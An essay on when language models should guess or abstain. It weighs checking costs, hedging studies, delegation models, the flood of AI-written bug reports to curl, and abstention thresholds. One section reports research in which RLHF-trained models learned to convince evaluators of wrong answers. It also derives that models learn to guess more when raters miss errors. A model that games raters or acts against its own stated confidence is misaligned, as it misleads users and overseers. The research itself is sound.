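Providing a source works best because it makes all 100 checks quicker, as one would expect from Fok and Weld's argument about verifiability. Checking is then quick enough that the user doesn't need marks. But a source is also the hardest option to provide. A model that could find a passage settling a question would usually be more than 20% likely to answer it correctly, so the guesses that most need a source are the least likely to have a good one.

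A ranked list helps only if the user can recognize the right candidate. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) cites an experiment in which people labelled images more accurately when they had to choose from a short set of candidates, and they could compare each label with the picture. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates an expert who can verify the candidates and a user who picks one at random. With the list above, the random user would be right 15% of the time, compared with 20% for taking the first candidate. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends putting the likeliest option first and keeping lists short, because people have to evaluate each option.

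### How well models sort their own answers

The example assumes that the model can separate its guesses from its sound answers. Researchers often measure this ability with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means confidence is no better than a coin toss. The AUC in the example is 0.93, but Yona and colleagues find values of mostly 0.70 to 0.85 in the literature on factual questions.

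They simulate a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and has an AUC of 0.71. The model would have to withhold 52% of its right answers to cut its error rate to 5% by abstaining. At an AUC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28%. This loss of right answers is their main reason for preferring hedged answers to abstention.

But a user with these stakes can safely skip checking the unmarked answers only if the marks catch nearly all the guesses. Suppose the model in the example fails to mark one of its 40 guesses. A user who trusts every unmarked answer then loses 70 minutes on that guess on average, and the total falls from 560 to 489.5 minutes, which is less than the 524 minutes from checking everything.

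Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, a preprint by an independent researcher, measured how much checking a model's stated confidence can save in office work. He gave four models six tasks from financial services:

- extracting fixed fields from fund documents
- screening names against a reference list
- reconciling account balances
- classifying clients under EU rules
- summarizing a filing with references to its text
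- comparing terms across several filings

Each model did each task three times in each of three set-ups. In the plain set-up, it only did the task. In the second, it also had to cite the source passage for each item, state its confidence, and decline to answer where the document gave no answer. In the third, it did all of this, then reread its output against the source and corrected it. The runs produced 5,093 scored items.

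Ahuja then calculated what share of the output a person would have to review to keep the error rate in the final work at or below 1%. The reviewer starts with the lowest-confidence items and stops at a cutoff. He set the cutoff on half of the cases and tested it on the other half to avoid the benefit of hindsight.

| Set-up | Accuracy | Share needing review | Cases within the error limit | Average time per run |
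|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2% | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
| Cites sources and states confidence | 94.8% | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| Also checks its own output | 94.8% | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

The 100% for the plain set-up follows from the method, since the reviewer can't choose what to skip without a stated confidence. The fall to 49% was measured, but the cutoff let too many errors through in three cases out of 20. The self-check saved a little more review, but it took nearly twice as long as the second set-up and broke the limit in four cases. Ahuja writes in the abstract that it is the only configuration that fails to hold the limit, but it did so in only one more case than the second set-up.

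The saving comes from the confidence scores, because the reviewer uses only those to decide what to skip. The calculation leaves out any time that the citations save on each check, since Ahuja counts items rather than minutes. It also assumes that the reviewer catches every error in the items they check (k = 1).

The confidence scores only weakly separated right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUC of 0.63 in the second set-up and 0.65 in the third. They would probably have saved the most checking on tasks such as extracting fields, where every model was right every time and a reviewer could skip almost everything. On summarizing, one of two tasks that used real filings, the AUC was only 0.52, so a reviewer who skipped the most confident items would have been about as likely to skip a wrong answer as a right one. In the same task, 7% of the passages that models cited didn't appear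 in the filing.

Ahuja used computer-generated documents for the other four tasks to be sure of the right answers, and he expects real documents to be harder. Even so, one of his answer keys was wrong, and for a time two models were marked wrong for correct answers. The study, which covered six tasks and four models, shows that stated confidence can cut review roughly in half on some kinds of work, but it gives little reason to expect the same on long real documents.

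### What people do when a model hedges

Reliable marks help only if people respond to them, and several recent experiments tested whether they do. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, used a puzzle in which a person tells a model which piece to place but can't see the board. They showed 210 people recorded moves, about 36% of which were right, and asked whether they would accept each one or step in. Each participant saw one of five versions.

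| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message plus a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with hedges on some of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges where the model was unsure | 60% | 50% |
| Original message plus a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

With the original message, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. The description alone helped a lot, because it let them compare the piece with the instruction. Hedging some of the moves that the researchers knew to be wrong worked almost as well as showing the board.

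No real system could place hedges that way, because doing so requires having the right answer already. The fourth version placed hedges using the model's own uncertainty, which on these moves separated right from wrong no better than chance. Of its hedged moves, 69% were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves. These hedges made people reject many right moves. People accepted 49% of the right moves that carried a hedge, while others who saw the same moves without one accepted 87%.

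People accepted wrong moves that the model had failed to hedge slightly more often than before (62%, up from 56%). This could be what *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) describes as the *implied truth effect*, in which people overestimate the accuracy of unlabelled content because other content has a warning. But the difference is small, and in the third version people became more suspicious of the unhedged errors too, with acceptance falling from 51% to 37%.

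In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) studied checking more directly. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with a prepared answer from a language model. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could open the links in the answer or search the web. One group saw no uncertainty scores, while the others saw scores for the whole answer, each step of the reasoning, or each word.

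None of the scores made people more accurate or faster. People checked less when they saw scores for each step. They clicked links at a rate of 0.32 per question, compared with 0.56 without scores, and searched at a rate of 0.25, compared with 0.34. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the scores as a substitute for outside evidence. Scores for each word raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. In every group, people accepted roughly half of the wrong answers.

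Marks could still be useful despite that result, because these scores were poor. The researchers deliberately left them uncorrected, since current models tend to be overconfident, and some participants noticed that the scores didn't match the quality of the answers. The questions were also hard to check. One participant reported searching the web carefully and being very confident in the results, but got only half the answers right. A mark can direct people to a doubtful answer, but it can't raise the catch rate of a check they can't do well.

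Marks may work better when they come with advice on what to check. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two displays based on the same estimates of which claims were doubtful. One labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. The other listed the doubtful phrases in order of priority, with a possible problem and a suggested check for each. Eighteen people used both displays to check long answers before handing them to an imaginary teammate, with five checks allowed per answer.

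People finished in 22 minutes on average with the list, compared with 29 with the labels. Each check took 2.7 minutes instead of 3.5, and people used an average of 0.13 of their five checks on correct claims, compared with 1.75. They judged the checked claims correctly 73% of the time with the list and 63% with the labels, but this difference could be due to chance. So the list reduced c and helped people choose what to check, but there is no firm evidence that it raised k. The study was also small, and all the participants were aged between 18 and 26. Six worried that following the list interrupted their reading, and one admitted reading the unmarked text less carefully.

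### Highlights and links

Highlighted evidence also makes checking faster. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged whether models had answered arithmetic and reading questions correctly. Students took 47 seconds per answer on average when the answer highlighted the facts it relied on, and 62 seconds without highlights. They also recognized right answers more often with highlights. The paper relates its results to other research in which misleading citations led people to trust wrong answers.

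That trade may not be worthwhile for users. In the filter example at 70% confidence, each percentage point of catch rate is worth about 16 seconds, so highlights that save 15 seconds per check would be a net loss if they lowered the catch rate by one point.

Links have a similar problem, because a user may take a link as evidence without opening it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes a phrase that suggests outside evidence exists from a link that lets the user inspect it. An answer that mentions "an official report" without linking to it is no easier to check, but it may make the user more confident.

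Two experiments varied the sources given with answers to see how people reacted. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), participants asked ChatGPT any question they liked and got an answer with zero, one or five citations. Some citations were genuine, and others were taken at random from other people's questions. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) showed each participant eight answers, one for each combination of right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without clickable sources.

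*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites research showing that people tend to trust answers with references, even fabricated or irrelevant ones. Their trust usually falls once they open the references and find them inaccurate. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* points out that even a genuine source can be hard for a user to identify or inspect. A source therefore lowers the threshold for giving a guess only to the extent that people open it, and it can do harm if they don't.

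### Whether users ignore hedges or tire of them

A common objection to marked guesses is that users soon stop noticing them. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) calls this warning fatigue and says that people who see the same disclaimer on every answer, whatever its topic or risk, come to treat it as background text. It also cites earlier research suggesting that users may keep relying on a system's output even when told it is uncertain. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings about AI systems that flatter their users. Detailed labels changed what people thought of the system, but no label made them less likely to be swayed by its advice.

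Both papers are mainly about general warnings, which are the same for every answer and so can't tell the user which answers to check. People in the puzzle experiment did respond to hedges on particular moves, and even rejected right moves because of them. The problem there was that the hedges were often in the wrong place. Yona and colleagues consider the complaint that users prefer confident answers and find constant hedging annoying. They reply that a model can flag a single date or line of code and leave the rest alone. But some people who saw scores for each word called them "visual noise", so marking small pieces of text isn't enough if the marks are everywhere.

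Little research has tested whether people tire of the marks and start to ignore them. Participants in the puzzle, medical and U-Lens experiments worked with the marks for less than an hour, whereas chatbot users may see them every day for years. If the marks are often wrong, people have good reason to ignore them.

Fatigue matters more when an unchecked guess does more harm. In the example with 100 questions, a marked guess saves half a minute if the user checks it and loses 70 minutes on average if the user overlooks the mark and acts on the guess. If users overlook more than about one mark in 140, the model should abstain. Cutting the check to twelve seconds raises that limit only to one in 40.

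Users can ignore more of the marks when the guess is a film title, which takes twelve seconds to check. With s = 10 and M = 15, a guess with a 20% chance of being right saves an average of 1.8 minutes if the user checks it and loses an average of 2 if not. Users could therefore ignore nearly half of the marks and still do better with the guesses than with "I don't know".

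## When someone else pays for the checking or the errors

Most of the users described so far checked the model's answers themselves, gained from the right ones and bore the loss from the wrong ones. The letting agent who ordered a filter for a tenant was an exception. Employees who use a model at work are often in the agent's position, because their employer and its clients bear most of the loss from an error.

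### Employees who delegate

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models an employee who can do a task alone or delegate it to an AI system and choose how much effort to put into checking the result. More effort exposes more errors, with diminishing returns, and an employee who finds an error redoes the task. The employee weighs the outcome against their own effort. The employer has more at stake in the outcome and gives less weight to the employee's effort.

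In the paper's example, the employee succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 14 units more than failure to the employee and 26 units more to the employer, and each unit of the employee's effort costs the employer 0.3.

If an employee can't spot the AI's errors, checking is useless. Delegating lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points, so the employee loses 14 × 0.1 = 1.4 units on average and is better off delegating any task that takes more than 1.4 units of effort. The employer loses 26 × 0.1 = 2.6 units on average and recovers 30% of the effort saved. When the task takes just over 1.4 units of effort, delegating leaves the employer about 2.2 units worse off.

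At that point, the employee switches from delegating nothing (at 1.39 units of effort per task) to delegating everything (at 1.41). The employee gains or loses the same amount from each delegated task, however many others they delegate, so if delegating one is worthwhile, delegating all of them is too.

Skill at checking produces a similar jump. Suppose the task takes 1 unit of effort. Below a certain level of skill, the employee does every task alone. Just above it, the employee delegates every task and puts three quarters of the maximum effort into checking, which exposes 35% of the AI's errors. The success rate falls from 75% to 74%, so the employee's better checking leaves the employer slightly worse off. The change from delegating without checks to delegating with them is gradual, because the employee checks a little at first and more as their skill rises.

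A better AI can leave an employer worse off. Take again an employee who can't spot the AI's errors, with a task that takes 1 unit of effort, and suppose the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%. At 65%, the employee would lose 1.4 units by delegating to save 1, so the employee does the work. At 70%, the employee would lose only 0.7, so the employee delegates. The task's success rate then falls from the employee's 75% to the AI's 70%, which leaves the employer 1 unit worse off per task, even though the employee knows exactly how good the AI is and hasn't made a mistake. With these numbers, the employer loses whenever the AI's success rate is between about 68% and 74%. Below that range the employee does the task, and above it the AI is good enough for the employer too.

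The jump depends partly on the assumption that delegating has no cost of its own. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises with the square of the share delegated, some employees delegate only part of their work and the change is smoother, but employers can still lose. They lose more often if employees overestimate the AI.

Huang and colleagues also show how to fit the model to data, using one of 33 clinicians from an existing set of X-ray readings. The clinician working alone matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 17 of 38 cases. The AI did so in 14, and the clinician with the AI's output did so in 15, taking about a third less time than alone. The clinician's catch rate in the fitted model is only 9%. We would expect this pattern from hurried checking, but the two-case drop in matches could easily be chance. Huang and colleagues say the exercise doesn't validate the model.

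### Bug reports that are free to send

The employee at least loses something when a task fails. People who send guesses to strangers may lose nothing.

The curl project maintains free software, installed billions of times, for transferring data over the internet. In April 2019 it started a bug bounty, paying for reports of security flaws submitted through HackerOne, a platform that handles such reports.

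Suppose a confirmed report earns the sender $500. If writing it takes $300 worth of work, sending it is profitable on average only when the maintainers are more than 60% likely to confirm it. If a language model writes it for $1, that cutoff falls to 0.2%. The maintainers' cutoff, c/s, doesn't change. If they need four hours to test a report and learning of a real flaw is worth 40 hours to them, their cutoff is 10%. Senders can therefore profit from reports with a 0.2% to 10% chance of being confirmed, even though testing those reports isn't worth the maintainers' time.

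Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and leads its development, announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the project would stop paying bounties on 31 January 2026 to try to reduce what he called "terror reporting". TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's explanation that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives" to find and invent problems in bad faith. In the slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg describes an invented report that attributed a crash that doesn't happen to a nonexistent function.

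The project had tried milder measures first. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, Stenberg added a form that asked senders to declare whether they had used AI. The form worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting that they had used AI. Bans did little, because a banned sender could open a new account the next day.

Invented reports have since almost disappeared. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg says that 15% to 16% of reports turned out to be real vulnerabilities, about the same as before AI. It isn't clear how much ending the bounty contributed to this improvement, because the models that write the reports probably improved over the same months.

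But the maintainers became busier. By April, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. On one day in May the project received 18, which Stenberg compared in his weekly email of 18 May 2026 to two months' worth two years earlier. In July the project stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a time, according to a press release from AISLE (2026), a company that uses AI to look for security flaws. According to Stenberg's slides, assessing a report takes hours to days, and better reports take longer. A maintainer can presumably dismiss a report about a nonexistent function quickly, but has to work through a plausible one to find out whether an attacker could exploit the problem.

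In November, Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, described 45 claimed vulnerabilities reported to curl by a service in which Anthropic scans open-source software for flaws. The project had asked to join the service. The maintainers confirmed five of the vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as no bug at all, and found one report completely wrong, since its proposed fix would have created the weakness it warned about. So 91% of the reports identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. Users had never run into many of the bugs, so the saving s from learning about them was small. Stenberg writes that the project may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this minor.

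The slides also quote an example from Contrast Security, a security vendor. An AI scan of a company's software cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would cost $128,000, or about $36 per finding, compared with about 9 cents to produce each one. Contrast has an interest in making raw AI scans look expensive, but even at three minutes per finding, the review would cost about 40 times as much as the scan.

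The maintainers can't ignore reports that aren't worth their time, because if they overlook a real flaw, curl's users bear the loss. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg rejects advice to disregard anything written with AI because doing so would leave users vulnerable. Dismissing minor flaws doesn't work either. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), he explains that if the project refuses to register a real vulnerability in the public catalogue, the sender can appeal and someone else will register it.

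Since 26 October 2026, the project has asked senders to post low- and medium-severity reports in public, where outsiders can help assess them. Stenberg expects this to spread the work among more people but not to reduce the work per report. Public reporting also gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users get the fix.

### Cheap guesses make checking dearer

A maintainer who spends an afternoon on one report can't spend it on another. Checking a guess means giving up more when many guesses compete for the same people, even if the check takes no longer. Kuhle includes this tradeoff in the model of research papers that yields the three bands of ignoring, verifying and trusting.

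In that model, authors gain something from every paper, such as a longer publication list, even if nobody reads it. They write more papers as writing gets easier. Readers have a fixed amount of attention, and checking each paper uses a fixed part of it. While they have attention to spare, c is zero. Once they don't, c is the value of the other checks they give up, and it rises with the number of papers.

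The table applies Kuhle's formulas to the paper's example, in which using a wrong result does twice as much harm as using a right one does good. The first column gives the cost of writing as a share of the cost at which readers can just manage to check everything.

| Cost of writing | Readers ignore authors below | Readers trust authors above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 |
| 58% | 0.30 | 0.85 |
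| 11% | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Close to zero | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Readers check the same number of papers, but that number shrinks toward zero as a share of the total. The checking cost rises until a check is no longer worth making, and both cutoffs then equal the threshold for users who can't check. If the same happened with the washing-machine filter, the threshold for giving the owner a guess would rise from 0.1 back to 0.9. A guess can be well worth giving to one user and still make guesses less useful to everyone once enough people produce them.

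Kuhle cites an experiment that fits the prediction that busy readers fall back on reputation. When a paper listed only its Nobel laureate co-author, 23% of referees recommended rejecting it, compared with 65% when it listed only a junior co-author. This shows that reputation matters to referees, but not that it matters more when submissions increase.

Kuhle proves that the checked band widens instead if the attention needed for a check falls proportionally faster than the cost of writing.

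Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that checking won't keep up with automation. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result is an expert's wage multiplied by the time it takes for an error to show, divided by the expert's experience. That time may be milliseconds for a program that won't compile and years for an investment. More experienced experts check faster, but their checks become more expensive if their wages rise faster than their experience. They expect a growing set of tasks that AI can do cheaply but people can't afford to check. Firms would still use AI for those tasks, because they keep the gains while others bear the cost of many of the errors.

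The argument relies heavily on two features of the model. First, computing power lowers the cost of automating but doesn't appear in the formula for the cost of verifying, so the gap between the two costs is an assumption. Second, Catalini and colleagues count a check that a machine can do, such as an automated test, as part of doing the task. Verification is then whatever people still have to judge for themselves, so it stays scarce almost by definition. The claim is more persuasive about those remaining judgements than about checking in general.

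The reports to curl suggest that both costs are falling, but unevenly. Stenberg notes that models now often supply a working demonstration of the flaw, which used to be complicated for reporters to produce and now takes "a prompt or two". That makes it easier to confirm that something goes wrong. But models are still poor at telling a security flaw from an ordinary bug, which is what the maintainers spend their time judging.

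Readers could also let a model do the checking. Kuhle considers a summary that reports the majority answer of all the papers on a question. Suppose independent papers are right 80% of the time and all the other papers copy their answer from the same model. When the model is wrong, the independent papers outvote it only if the copies make up less than 37.5% of the literature. Above that share, the summary repeats the model's error, and everyone who relies on it makes the same mistake. Catalini and colleagues similarly object to using AI to verify AI, because systems with the same blind spots will approve each other's errors.

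### Learning from raters who miss errors

Developers commonly train models on human ratings, which makes the kinds of answers people rate highly more likely. The rater does the checking, but later users bear the loss from errors the rater misses. We can use the quantities already defined to work out how this affects the model's readiness to guess. The result is our own derivation, not a published finding.

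Suppose raters deduct nothing for a right answer, s for "I don't know" and M for a wrong answer that they catch. They catch a share k of wrong answers and rate the rest as if they were right. A model that answers then loses (1 − p) × k × M on average, and one that abstains loses s. The policy with the best ratings is to answer whenever

p ≥ 1 − s/(kM).

The table gives this learned threshold for s = 10 and M = 100. The last column shows the threshold that would be best for users if they could check for free with the same catch rate.

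| Catch rate k | Threshold the model learns | Best threshold for users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.89 |

As errors get harder to see, the model learns to require less confidence before it answers, although users would be better off if it required more. If raters catch every error, the model learns to withhold guesses that users could have tested themselves. It learns to answer everything when raters catch only one error in ten, even though users can't test those answers either. Accuracy benchmarks also push the confidence threshold to zero, but because they deduct no more for an error than for "I don't know".

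Experiments on users give a rough idea of how low k can be. In the study of film questions, people who saw only wrong advice avoided a wrong answer about 21% of the time if they were paid for accuracy and 8% if they weren't. If raters caught 21% of errors, they would teach the model a threshold of 0.52. If they caught only 8%, any guess would be worth giving. Professional raters presumably do better, since checking is their job, and developers can raise k with answer keys and automatic tests.

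*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examined this kind of training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Evaluators had three to ten minutes to judge each answer to a reading question or programming task. Training made the models better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on the reading questions and 18% on the programming tasks.

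This supports the premise that models learn to exploit what raters miss. The formula treats the catch rate k as fixed, but in the experiment, training lowered it. If k fell from 0.5 to 0.25 during training, the learned threshold would fall from 0.8 to 0.6. However, Wen and colleagues measured accuracy and persuasion, not how often models abstained, so their result doesn't test the threshold. One could test it by training copies of one model with raters of different known catch rates and comparing how often each copy says "I don't know".

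A developer who knows k can correct for it by deducting M/k for each error that raters catch. With k = 0.1, the deduction for a caught error is ten times as large, and the learned threshold returns to 0.9. The developer can estimate k by planting known errors among the answers. But the correction works only if all errors are about equally easy to catch. If raters notice wrong dates and miss wrong reasoning, a heavier deduction teaches the model to be careful about dates but not about reasoning.

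### Liability

If the letting agent had to compensate the tenant, the agent would bear the whole hundred minutes and would check the part number. The cutoff for ordering without a check would rise from 0.9 back to 0.989. Catalini and colleagues similarly want liability rules that make firms bear the rare, large losses their AI systems cause, and they expect an industry that insures AI output to develop around those rules.

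A bonus for success can cost the employer more than it saves. In the example with the 70% AI, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the employee, who would go back to doing the task if it were worth more than 20. If the employer provided the other 6 units as a bonus for each success, it would pay out 4.5 units per task to avoid a loss of 1. A penalty for failure costs the employer less, though employees may want higher wages for taking the risk. Huang and colleagues find that even a small bonus improves the employer's result with some employees and worsens it with others.

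Liability also requires somebody to notice the error and trace it to its source. That is realistic for an overloaded lift or an invented court case, but much less so for someone who reinstalled their operating system and may never learn that changing one setting would have been enough. Liability is therefore weakest for errors that nobody ever notices, which are also the ones raters are most likely to reward.

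### Audits and pay for checking

An employer can instead check a random sample of the work with a better and more expensive method. If the audit covers one task in ten, the penalty for an error it finds has to be ten times as large to have the same average effect as auditing every task, for the same reason that the developer divides M by k. Very large penalties may be unfair or impossible to collect, so in practice the employer has to audit more often or accept less careful work. Audits don't help if no better method exists.

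Huang and colleagues also consider paying employees for the checking itself. In their example, a payment of 0.2 for each unit of effort makes more employees check what they delegate, and it reduces but doesn't eliminate the cases in which the AI lowers the employer's result. To pay for effort, the employer has to be able to observe it. A log can record that someone opened a source document, but not whether they compared it with the model's answer.

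### Charging the sender

When the guess comes from a stranger, the receiver could charge for reading it. If senders paid the checking cost c for each report and received s for each one that held up, their average gain would be ps − c, the same as the receiver's, so they would send only the reports that the receiver wants.

A refundable deposit would have much the same effect. If the reward is $500 and writing a report costs almost nothing, a $56 deposit that the sender forfeits if the report is wrong makes it unprofitable to send one with less than about a 10% chance of being right. A deposit would also solve the problem that made curl's bans ineffective, because a sender who opened a new account would have to pay again.

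But a deposit would put off volunteers who have found a real flaw and don't want to risk money on a stranger's verdict, which can be hard to predict. Most of the 45 findings in the November batch were real bugs wrongly labelled as vulnerabilities, and the curl project had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. A project that keeps the deposits on rejected reports also makes money by rejecting them.

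Instead of paying money, senders can test their guesses before passing them on. According to AISLE's press release, the curl project judged 28 of the 29 findings the company sent in August valid, and Stenberg praised the "team of skilled humans" behind them. By then AISLE had been sending accurate reports for months, and in late August he asked it to review the whole codebase. Such a sender has a reputation to lose, unlike a stranger with a new account. The company's own figures aren't directly comparable with the five confirmed vulnerabilities out of 45 in November, when the maintainers were applying a stricter standard to code that AISLE had already searched.

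## Setting the threshold task by task

A sender who tests reports before passing them on is working out what the receiver would want to see. A model has to do something similar for every question, usually without knowing much about the person who asked. The formulas for users who check and users who don't can be turned into a procedure:

1. Work out what the user will do if the model abstains. The saving s is how much better off a right answer would leave them.
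2. Estimate the wrong-answer loss M, including losses that fall on other people.
3. Find the cheapest check that would catch many of the likely errors, and estimate its cost c and catch rate k. If the user would make the check only half the time, halve both.
4. Calculate the threshold with the check, 1 − (s − c)/(ks + (1 − k)M), and without it, 1 − s/M. The lower of the two is t.
5. Give the answer if p is at least t. If the lower threshold is the one with the check, tell the user what to check, because the answer may not be worth having otherwise.

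The table applies this to four requests. All the inputs are invented for illustration, in minutes.

| Request | s | c | k | M | Threshold with check | Threshold without | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title of a half-remembered film | 20 | 0.5 | 1 | 25 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Text-matching pattern, with tests | 15 | 1 | 0.95 | 300 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Whether a court case supports a point | 30 | 20 | 0.9 | 3,000 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
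| Drug dose, asked by a layperson | 60 | 45 | 0.5 | 10,000 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.994 |

A text-matching pattern is a short piece of code that finds specific text in a file, such as every postcode. A programmer can test it on prepared examples in a minute but would need fifteen minutes to write it unaided.

The lawyer's fallback is to read the whole decision. Checking the model's claim is only a little quicker. The lawyer can go straight to the relevant passage but still has to find out whether a higher court has overturned the decision.

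The person asking about a dose would otherwise wait an hour for an advice line to call back. They could spend 45 minutes checking the answer against medical websites, but they would miss half the errors because they can't tell which warnings apply to them. That check is worth making only if it takes less than 30 minutes, so the threshold comes from the rule for users who don't check.

### Which estimate matters most

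The inputs are rough, so the next table recalculates the threshold with one input changed at a time to show how much an error in each one matters.

| Change | Film | Pattern | Court case | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.025 | 0.52 | 0.969 | 0.994 |
| Fallback takes twice as long | 0.013 | 0.33 | 0.887 | 0.985 |
| Check takes half as long | 0.013 | 0.50 | 0.939 | 0.993 |
| Check misses half as many errors | 0.025 | 0.37 | 0.944 | 0.994 |
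| Wrong answer does half the harm | 0.025 | 0.36 | 0.944 | 0.988 |

For the film, the threshold depends only on the ratio c/s. If a search engine would find the title in a minute, s falls to 1 and the threshold rises to 0.5.

Better tests would lower the threshold for the pattern far more than a faster check, which would barely change it. If the tests caught 99% of errors instead of 95%, the threshold would drop to 0.22.

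The court case depends most on the fallback, because the lawyer gains only ten minutes from a right answer after checking it. Doubling s from 30 to 60 minutes raises that gain to 40 minutes.

No single change brings the threshold for the dose below 0.98. A pharmacist could check the model's guess in a few minutes and catch nearly every error, but could also supply the dose. The fallback then takes as long as the check, as with the plate in the lift, so the guess saves no time and the model does best to send the user to the pharmacist.

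### Splitting a request

One request often calls for several answers with different thresholds. Suppose a lawyer remembers a case but not its name, and asks the model what it was called and what the court decided. Finding the name without the model would take ten minutes. Looking up a suggested name takes one, and the lawyer will recognize the right case, so the threshold for the name is 0.1. The threshold for what the court decided is still 0.97. If the model is 60% sure of each, it should give the name and leave the lawyer to read the decision.

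The text-matching pattern also has two parts, the rule for which postcodes are valid and the code that matches them. The programmer's tests catch slips in the code. But if the model wrongly says that no postcode starts with a zero, and the programmer doesn't know better, the tests will contain the same mistake. The model therefore needs a confidence of 0.95 in the rule, and should ask for the official format if it isn't that sure. Then it can guess at the code.

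Even the question about the dose has a part the model can answer. It can decline to give a dose and say which service takes calls at night. If that shortens the user's wait from 60 minutes to 10, the model has saved the user 50 minutes without guessing. The user will also find out within a minute if the phone number is wrong.

### Telling a model the threshold

Thresholds like these are useful only if a model can act on them. The simplest test is to state a threshold and see what the model does. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) did this with four models and the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA. Their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, is the *Nature* version of the preprint on why models guess. They call a question *open rubric* if it states how errors and abstentions will count. Their instructions offered partial credit for abstaining.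 For example, if "I don't know" earns 75% of the credit for a right answer, answering is the better choice only when the model is more than 75% confident.

They also tried a simple way of catching errors. The model answers twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table gives the average score per question at a threshold of 0.5, where a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses one and an abstention earns nothing.

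| Model | Not told the scoring | Not told, with agreement test | Told the scoring | Told, with agreement test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

All four models did better when told the scoring. But for every model except Grok 4, using only the agreement test worked at least as well as using only the instruction. Kalai and colleagues used default settings and don't present the scores as a fair ranking of the models.

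They also stated thresholds of 0, 0.75 and 0.9. With one exception, models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At 0.75 and 0.9, all four models scored below zero without the agreement test, so a model that always abstained would have beaten them. A score below zero also means that the share of right answers among those given was below the threshold, so fewer than 75% were right when the instructions asked for answers only above 75% confidence.

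A threshold of zero was easier to follow. On the same questions, GPT-5-mini abstained 63.2% of the time when the instructions didn't mention scoring, and 1.5% of the time when they asked for a best guess. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, so about one in eleven of the extra answers was right. Those guesses would be useless to most people, but they would be worth giving for the film, where the threshold is 0.025. A model that withholds them by default is too cautious for the film, and asking for a best guess corrects this.

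### Penalties up to 100 points

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a more discouraging result. Its test, RiskEval, gives a model one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining, and a stated penalty for a wrong answer. The researchers varied the penalty up to 100 points, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.99. They tested ten models on school mathematics, graduate-level science questions and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions.

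The models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty, and their stated confidence didn't change much either. Wang and colleagues then explicitly told the models to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer, but this made practically no difference.

Next, they had a simple program, rather than the models, decide which answers to submit. It compared each model's stated confidence with the threshold and withheld the answers that fell below it. On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of ten or more, this improved the scores of all ten models. On a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-nano's average rose from −0.69 to just below zero, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from −0.52 to −0.17.

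Wang and colleagues conclude that models often know how uncertain they are but don't act on it. Their results on Humanity's Last Exam are better evidence that models don't act on their uncertainty than that they know it. Even with the program making the decision, all ten models scored below zero, so always abstaining would still have been better. The estimates of p were too poor for a rule to work well. On average, stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by 47 to 85 percentage points, depending on the model.

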